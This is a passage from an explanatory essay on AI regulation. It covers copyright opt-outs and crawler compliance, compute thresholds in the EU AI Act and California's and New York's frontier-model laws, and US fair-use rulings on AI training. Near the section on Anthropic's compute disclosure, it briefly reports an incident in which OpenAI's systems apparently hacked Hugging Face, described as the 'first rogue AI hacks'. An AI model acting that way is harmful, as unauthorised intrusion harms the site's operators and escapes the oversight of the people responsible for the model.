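Reposting is the more serious gap for people whose work spreads. Suppose the illustrator with the fox has eighty drawings on her own site and blocks every AI crawler. Fans, a print shop and a picture-sharing platform have together reposted sixty of them. A developer that respects every opt-out will skip her site but still collect the sixty. She cannot edit the platform's robots.txt, and few of the people who reposted the drawings had any reason to add a reservation. Szpunar would forbid copying from evidently illegal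 sources, but a picture-sharing platform is not one.

Songwriters are even worse off, since their lyrics circulate mainly on sites run by others. Models are most likely to memorise the works that people repost most often, so opt-outs are least effective for the works whose copies are most likely to be in the weights.

One solution would be to attach the reservation to the work itself. An owner would register a drawing once, and developers would check everything they collect against the register, using software that recognises altered versions. This is feasible for pictures and music, which platforms already match this way. It is harder for short texts, and an illustrator would have to trust the register with her whole portfolio.

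### How many owners opt out, and which crawlers obey

The best-known study of opt-outs, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), audited about 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets and found that restrictions had multiplied within a year. By April 2024, robots.txt fully barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, one of those datasets, and from about 28% of the text in its most actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

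By 2024, owners had reserved 5% of the web if only robots.txt counts, but 45% if website terms written in plain language count. The higher figure is probably too high, because some terms forbid crawling without mentioning mining, and a court might not read every such clause as a reservation under Article 4.

Opt-out rates also underestimate how many owners object, because some who object do not know how to opt out or cannot do so. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt, but many of the artists did not know about the file or could not change it on the services that hosted their portfolios.

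Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is less consistent. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues changed the instructions on real websites and watched what crawlers did. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including those that fetch pages for AI search, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits from alarm about crawlers, and its figure combines crawlers that collect training data with those that fetch pages to answer a user. Its count may also be too low, because crawlers that pretend to be a person's browser are hard to count.

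#### The code of practice

The EU has tried to get AI developers to commit formally to obeying opt-outs. The copyright chapter of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

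Signatories agree to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable signals, such as metadata. They also agree not to bypass paywalls and to exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They promise safeguards against infringing output and a contact point for complaints.

The promise about reservations covers crawling that a company does itself or commissions. It does not cover datasets that other people collected earlier, such as C4 and its successors, or specify which of the many rival signals a developer must recognise. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of signals, with a deadline of 23 January 2026. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, though it does not stop a chatbot from fetching the page to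 answer a question.

#### Evidence that would show whether opt-outs work

An auditor could easily check compliance by comparing a developer's logs of every page its crawler downloaded with archived robots.txt files, then counting the pages collected against an owner's instructions. But developers do not publish those logs. Szpunar refers owners to the public summary of training data, but under the Commission's template, large companies are asked to name only the top tenth of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. That list might include a regional newspaper but almost certainly not the illustrator.

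An owner can test whether her opt-out was ignored by publishing invented sentences only on a page where she has reserved her rights. She can later check whether a model assigns them a higher probability than similar sentences she never published. A clear difference would show that somebody had copied the page against her instructions. The test requires many sentences, repeated often enough for the model to learn them, and it cannot show who did the copying, since the developer may have bought the text from somebody else.

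None of this would establish that opting out gives an owner any bargaining power, which Szpunar's treatment of licensing assumes and Schrepel disputes. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. Leaving the pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but it hurt their performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few big publishers own much of the literature. A medical publisher that opts out can therefore expect a developer to approach it about a licence. A general news site that opts out will probably just be missing from the dataset, and its owner can judge its bargaining power by whether anyone then offers to pay.

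## Compute thresholds in AI safety law

The AI Act's copyright duty, and the code of practice that explains how to meet it, apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission looks first at how much computation its developer used to train it. A larger amount brings extra safety duties. California and New York also use an amount of computation to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. These amounts are called compute thresholds. Like the mining directive's phrase "any automated analytical technique", they tie a legal duty to a technical fact about how something was built.

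### What a FLOP count measures

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these operations, so anyone who knows the model's size and the length of its training text can estimate the total. Predicting one token takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A training run therefore needs about 6 × weights × tokens FLOPs.

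Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, has 70 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU's threshold for extra safety duties, 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two.

A FLOP count does not reflect how precise each operation is, although chips do less precise arithmetic faster. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, while older chips are about twice as fast. Two developers could therefore rent the same Rubin chips for the same month and report totals that differ by a factor of about four, if one used 8-bit numbers and the other 16-bit. California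 also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching to them.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A law on dangerous models would ideally measure danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can, however, estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. The AI Act's expectation of early notice, set out in its recitals, relies on this. Under California's statute, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions and must aim for new ones that companies can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

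Computation also tracks what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. Among models that share a training recipe, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. The paper's estimated slope implies that ten times as much computation adds about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier.

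Most companies fall outside the law because the computation needed to reach its threshold costs too much. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 25,000 chips for about 116 days and cost roughly $139 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, and one of 10²³ about $140,000. Californian lawmakers still thought the computation test alone might burden start-ups, so an Assembly committee limited the heavier duties to companies with annual revenue above $100 million. Later amendments raised that figure to $500 million.

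### The thresholds in force

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. The EU's negotiators had settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, when outsiders thought only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had passed it.

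| Text | Threshold | What follows | What the total includes | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
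| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, images or video | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose | The same | The Commission |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The model is a "frontier model" | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The Legislature |
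| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model" | Modelled on California's rule | The legislature |

Under the AI Act, a provider of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the condition, and may argue in the notice that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as the size of the training data, test results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

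The 10²³ figure is only indicative. The guidelines give the example of a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech, which exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if its changes take more than a third of the original training computation. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵, the original developer remains the only provider. The Commission does not seem to have changed either figure by early December 2026.

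SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when releasing one. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

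Under California's SB 53, no official can extend the law to a model below its compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), the bill's supporters answered opponents by excluding foundation models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. The earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses SB 1047's initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

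Newsom has since moved towards his earlier position. In November 2026 his administration published a report recommending baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The standards would take effect only if the Legislature enacted them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments that bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier models by October 2026 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

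### Why the same capability needs less computation each year

Engineers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, such as better algorithms, cleaner data and new training methods. A FLOP count does not measure these improvements.

Ho and colleagues estimate how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. They model capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the training computation, k is the slope within one family of models, and b is the quality of the training recipe. If k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 in a year, the computation needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Developers could train a model with that capability below the threshold in California's law almost at once, and below the threshold for the EU's presumption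 after about fifteen months.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and get yearly savings ranging from none to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold. The table starts from a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
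|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Twentyfold (Llama 3.1 alone) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates for reasons they cannot explain. But even at the threefold rate, models trained with just enough compute to meet a legal threshold are noticeably stronger two years after the legislature sets it.

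The calculation also assumes that savings are the same at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10²⁰ FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient. If that pattern is common, a developer trying to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP gets only part of the savings, and the last column of the table is more reliable than the third.

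A regulator who keeps a compute threshold fixed needs to know how much the models just below it improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at constant computation rises by about 0.3 a year, more than half of the frontier's total gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less computation than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about one year's progress at the frontier. A compute threshold between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

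### Distillation and thinking time

Developers can also shift computation to steps that a law may not count. In distillation, a large "teacher" model generates training examples for a smaller "student" model, which learns to imitate it. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating two trillion tokens of examples, at about two operations per weight per token, takes another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion weights on those examples then takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

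California's definition mentions the training run and later modifications but not synthetic data, so the student's total may be only 6 × 10²³ operations. The EU also counts the computation used to generate the examples, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁴, still under half of its threshold. On a natural reading, neither counts the teacher's own training, because its developer spent that computation on a different model. New York's legislature addressed this gap in its bill of June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Reason Foundation, which favours California's narrower approach, describes cost tests like these as part of a growing patchwork of state definitions.

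The sixfold estimate is also incomplete because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. They did so because the computation used to train a distilled model is a poor measure of the total computation behind its abilities.

A model can also use more computation when it answers, as reasoning models do by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. A model with 400 billion weights uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of a thousand tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. A training threshold treats both uses the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the capability scale, and o1, an early reasoning model, scores 2.28 at high effort, a gain equal to about eleven months of frontier progress. Part of that gain came from extra training by reinforcement learning, which California does count. The rest depends on how long the user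 lets the model think, and the developer can change that after release without retraining.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave an upper bound for many of its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks public estimates have typically been too high. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN relays a clarification that the total includes post-training, so Anthropic did not stay under the figure by leaving out reinforcement learning.

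In California, a model trained with under 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But the act requires a transparency report for each frontier model, so it would require none for most of this year's Claude releases. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, but it could stop doing so for those models without violating SB 53. New York's law will have the same gap from January.

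The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be outside both state laws but over the EU threshold, so Anthropic would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ would not be presumed to fall under those duties, and they would apply only after a finding about its actual capabilities. Anthropic has not published totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell how many are above the EU threshold. All of them are presumably far above 10²³, so the copyright duty applies to them either way.

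Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued on the same day that California's threshold had already failed once. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks, he said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. This is apparently the hack by OpenAI's systems described in Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Pho reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, calls that a mistake.

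McCandlish described 10²⁶ as a starting point that Anthropic had accepted when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he cannot see their figures. At the sixfold rate, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress. If lawmakers adopted 10²⁵ in early 2027, they would be back where they are now by mid-2028.

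### Too low or too high

A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote has made the compute threshold politically contentious. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the bill leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

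Four days after that remark, Anthropic's disclosure cast doubt on the factor of 100. Most of the company's models this year are less than ten times above the proposed threshold, and some of those were at the frontier. Nesov's working figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 would put Anthropic's larger models about 30 times above the threshold.

Sacks's prediction about growth is better supported. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before. The number grows because computation gets cheaper while budgets increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier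 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick calls the result "scope creep" and points to the state's yearly review as the remedy.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these forecasts may have started from totals that were too high, at least for one company, but it does not change the direction they predict. A start-up that could not have afforded a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 may do one routinely in 2028, when a model trained at that scale will be well behind the leading ones.

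Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, and misses more models below it that can do what only frontier models could do when lawmakers set it. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one error but worsens the other. Which error matters more depends on what the law is meant to control. If it is meant to control the most advanced models, because nobody knows yet what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it is meant to control a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network without help, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to develop.

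The AI Act does not make clear whether its compute threshold should rise or fall over time. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise. But Article 51, which requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and these are mostly reasons to lower it.

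### A first filter or a poor proxy

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance. They concede that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but argue that no other measure is at once correlated with capability, easy to quantify, known to developers before training and checkable by an outside party. They therefore want regulators to use it as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, including through tests of their capabilities, and only those tests would decide which precautions developers must take. Models below it would mostly be left alone, which would save small developers the expense of proving that their models are harmless.

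Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so setting a threshold above the models then in use meant guessing about models nobody had seen. If governments insist on thresholds, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the distribution of models changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

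The evidence since then supports each of them on a different point. Within one family of models at one time, more computation reliably gives more capability, so a regulator choosing which of several unreleased models to examine first would do well to start with the one trained with the most computation. But the relationship shifts by a factor of several each year, as Hooker argued, and GPT-5 and this year's Claude models show that computation can be a misleading guide to capability even among models released months apart.

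A moving threshold like Hooker's can keep the number of covered models steady, which answers Sacks. Kumar and Manning found that a similar rule, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover 14 to 16 models a year. But a model that can help an attacker is still dangerous after larger ones come out. If a law covered only the ten largest training runs of each year, later models of the same ability would escape scrutiny once ten larger ones were being trained every year.

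Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check the total also looks weaker now. Nesov had put one group of Claude models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after the disclosure he revised his guess to roughly a quarter of that. He follows prices and chip supply more closely than most officials could. A regulator with the legal power to demand a developer's records or a cloud company's bills could settle most cases. Without that power, applying the threshold depends on developers' own calculations.

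Diplomats would have a harder time with compute thresholds than domestic regulators would. Proposals for international agreements on AI often assume that inspectors can watch the large clusters of chips and ignore the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring has to cover more computation over time, or a large amount from the start, because a given capability needs less hardware every year. backslashN draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's statement, and worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous models, if they are not already.

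How well a compute threshold works as a first filter depends on the stage that follows, and the laws differ more in that stage than in their numbers. In the EU, a provider above 10²⁵ can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, but the Commission has to learn about a dangerous small model in time, and a developer below the threshold has little reason to report one. In California, the threshold alone defines a frontier model. The revenue test that follows can exempt developers from the heavier duties but can't add a model. Hooker's criticism and the sixfold arithmetic therefore apply more strongly to California, because nobody there can correct an individual error without a new statute.

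Supporters of the Californian approach can answer that a definition is easier to accept when officials cannot stretch it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal institute's comments on the study that preceded SB 53, defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate. It also notes that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and need updating. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

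The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The Department must consider whether the definitions "accurately reflect technological developments" and prefer ones that are early, simple and verifiable. After Anthropic's disclosure, the accuracy requirement gives it a reason to lower the FLOP threshold or to cover models in some other way, such as by company size or capability tests. Legislators originally chose a FLOP count because it is early, simple and verifiable.

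## What a legal definition should be tied to

California's officials are reviewing which fact a judge or official must find before a legal duty applies. The people who drafted copyright exceptions had to make the same choice for permissions. The EU tied its mining exceptions to a technique, Japan and Britain tied theirs to a purpose (use without enjoyment in Japan, non-commercial research in Britain), and the safety laws rely on a quantity. American copyright law has no mining exception and relies on fair use.

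Lawyers call fair use a standard, because a court judges the copying by its aims and effects after it has happened. A rule, such as a FLOP threshold, fixes in advance what counts. Japan's exception is somewhere between the two, because a court must work out what the copier intended and may have to weigh the harm.

### Doubtful cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why any wording leaves doubtful cases. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" has a settled core, which includes private cars, and an uncertain edge, which includes roller skates and electric toy cars. Hart gave two reasons for this uncertainty. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aim is unsettled too. They wanted a quiet park, but until a toy car arrives they have not decided whether a child's pleasure is worth a little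 noise. Someone has to decide that when the case arises, because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle it.

The history of the mining directive fits this description well. A word-frequency study is a core example of an "automated analytical technique". Chatbot training emerged as an edge case after 2022 and created a conflict between new products and writers' incomes that no legislator weighs in the published papers.

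Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic, thought that even a word's core meaning depends on the rule's purpose. In his example, veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule against vehicles keeps it out. Dornis and Stober similarly argue that chatbot training falls outside the purpose of the mining exceptions.

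Even with a numerical threshold, someone has to decide which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game a threshold if the count covered only the final training run, or left out discarded branches and repeated computation. Suppose a company abandons a run after 4 × 10²⁵ operations, changes the data, and trains again from scratch using another 7 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ with the abandoned run and 7 × 10²⁵ without it, and California's threshold lies between the two. The statute mentions the original run and later modifications, but this does not clearly settle whether the abandoned run counts.

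### How fair use absorbed generative AI

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, passed in 1976, lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges have since applied them to videocassette recorders, image search and the scanning of whole libraries, without Congress having to write an exception for any of these.

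Two judges of the federal court for the Northern District of California issued the first major rulings on training generative AI in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup assessed each use of Anthropic's copies separately. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that scanning the bought copies was also fair use because it only replaced paper with a more convenient format. He held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use.

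Alsup also assumed, for the purposes of the ruling, that the models had memorised the books nearly word for word. This did not change the result, because software around the models filtered their answers and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. In Munich, the court held that the mining exceptions did not protect OpenAI because its models had memorised lyrics.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court disagreed with Alsup in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing works. Chhabria, whose market-dilution argument Rosati adopts, replied that teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. Meta still won because the plaintiffs lacked evidence, but the ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued.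 Publishers Weekly quotes Chhabria as writing that plaintiffs with better evidence "will often win". But he refused to count the fees that the authors might have charged for training, the harm that European critics of free training find easiest to prove.

After the two rulings, a company planning a training run that July still could not know whether competition from non-infringing text would count against it. It also could not be sure how much the source of its copies mattered, since Meta too had downloaded books from pirate libraries, after considering spending up to $100 million on licences. Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Because the parties settled, no appeal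 court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

The first appeal on AI training concerned Ross's legal search engine, which is not generative. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that it had used Thomson Reuters' headnotes only in training, where no customer saw them. The court considered what the training was for, and found that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) quotes the court's view that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, and copying them was quicker than writing training questions from ten million free judgments, but neither fact helped its case.

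In April 2026 the same appeal court had considered a website that republished copyrighted building standards word for word. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the judges thought the website had probably shown fair use, because it told the public what the law is and the standards body had not proved lost sales. Under Japan's non-enjoyment test the two cases would start from opposite positions, because Ross made copies that nobody was meant to read, while the website published its copies for people to read. The American judges cared more about how the copying affected the owner than about whether anybody saw the copies.

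Lawyers disagree about how far the Ross ruling reaches. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks it should worry the makers of generative models (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Lawyers are likely to test its reasoning almost at once in pending suits over generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question was still open in American courts on 5 November 2026.

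The uncertainty was expensive for Ross. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) recounts. The trial judge first declined to decide fair use himself, then changed his mind in February 2025, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on Matthew Sag's website. The appeal court ruled five years after Ross closed.

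### One permission drafted four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to let people copy works they may lawfully read without asking the owner. It could attach any of these conditions:

- Technique: the copies are for automated analysis.
- Purpose: the copier does not intend anyone to enjoy the expression in the works.
- Quantity: the copier trains no model on them that takes more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Standard: the copying is fair, given its purpose and its effect on the market for the works.

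Three projects show the differences. A university charts the vocabulary of a million newspaper articles. A company trains a general language model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A start-up takes a finished model with 8 billion weights and trains it further on one novelist's twelve books, so that customers can order new novels in her style. At 100,000 words each, the books contain about 1.6 million tokens, so training on them twenty times takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10⁷, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

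| Draft | Word-trend study | General language model | Model that imitates one novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Allowed | Allowed, if training counts as analysis | Allowed, if training counts as analysis |
| Purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Refused if the start-up wants her characters or sentences; disputed if it wants only her style |
| Quantity | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Standard | Allowed | Depends on where the copies came from and on proof of market harm | Probably refused |

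A court that applies the technique draft has to interpret one phrase only once, and every developer then knows the answer. But the draft treats the imitation tool the same as the general model, although the tool targets one writer's income.

The purpose draft separates the two only if there is evidence of what the start-up intended. The result also depends on which purpose the drafters choose. If they had written "non-commercial research", as Britain did, the company could not train its general model. A university, however, could build the tool that imitates the novelist if it did so purely for study.

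The quantity draft gives the worst results here. It forbids the general model, to which any single novel contributes almost nothing, and allows a tool that takes four million times less computation and does the novelist far more harm. A limit of 1% on any one author's share of the training text would catch the tool, where the novelist's share is 100%, but the start-up could get under the limit by adding 160 million tokens of free text. Even training on the whole mixture twenty times would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs a little over $200 in chip rental.

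The standard fits the tool best, because the thirteen authors in Chhabria's case lacked evidence of lost sales, and a service advertised under a novelist's name might well produce that evidence. Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren would help the start-up if the new novels copied none of her sentences. But the copying happens before the first sale, and nobody can be sure how the standard will apply until the tool has been on sale for a while.

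### How often the question comes up

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law is given its content. Officials decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards. A rule costs more to create, but a standard costs more in each case, both for the court and for everyone who pays a lawyer to predict its decision. If a rule costs R to write, and each case costs s under a standard and r under the rule, the rule is cheaper overall when n × (s − r) is greater than R, where n is the number of cases. In an invented example, a rule that costs $20 million to write and saves $400,000 per case pays for itself after fifty cases.

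A rule suits word-trend studies because they are numerous and much alike. A rule also suits training general-purpose models, because many developers copy the same works in the same way. American copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits, and each court weighs the four factors of the fair use standard again. Models that imitate one writer differ more in their aims and effects, so a standard suits them better.

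The most advanced AI models, by contrast, are few enough for officials to examine individually. Kumar and Manning counted 14 to 16 models a year near the largest training run. Officials also have good reason to examine each one, since a wrong decision might have very serious consequences. Kaplow's argument therefore weighs against the present American arrangement, in which courts apply a standard to dozens of similar copyright suits while California applies a fixed number to a handful of dissimilar models.

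Timing limits that argument. A court can rule on a copyright infringement years later because money can usually make up for it, but money cannot make up for a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 is meant to prevent. Judging advanced models case by case is useful only if a regulator does it before release, which is closer to licensing medicines than to fair use.

### Technology-neutral wording

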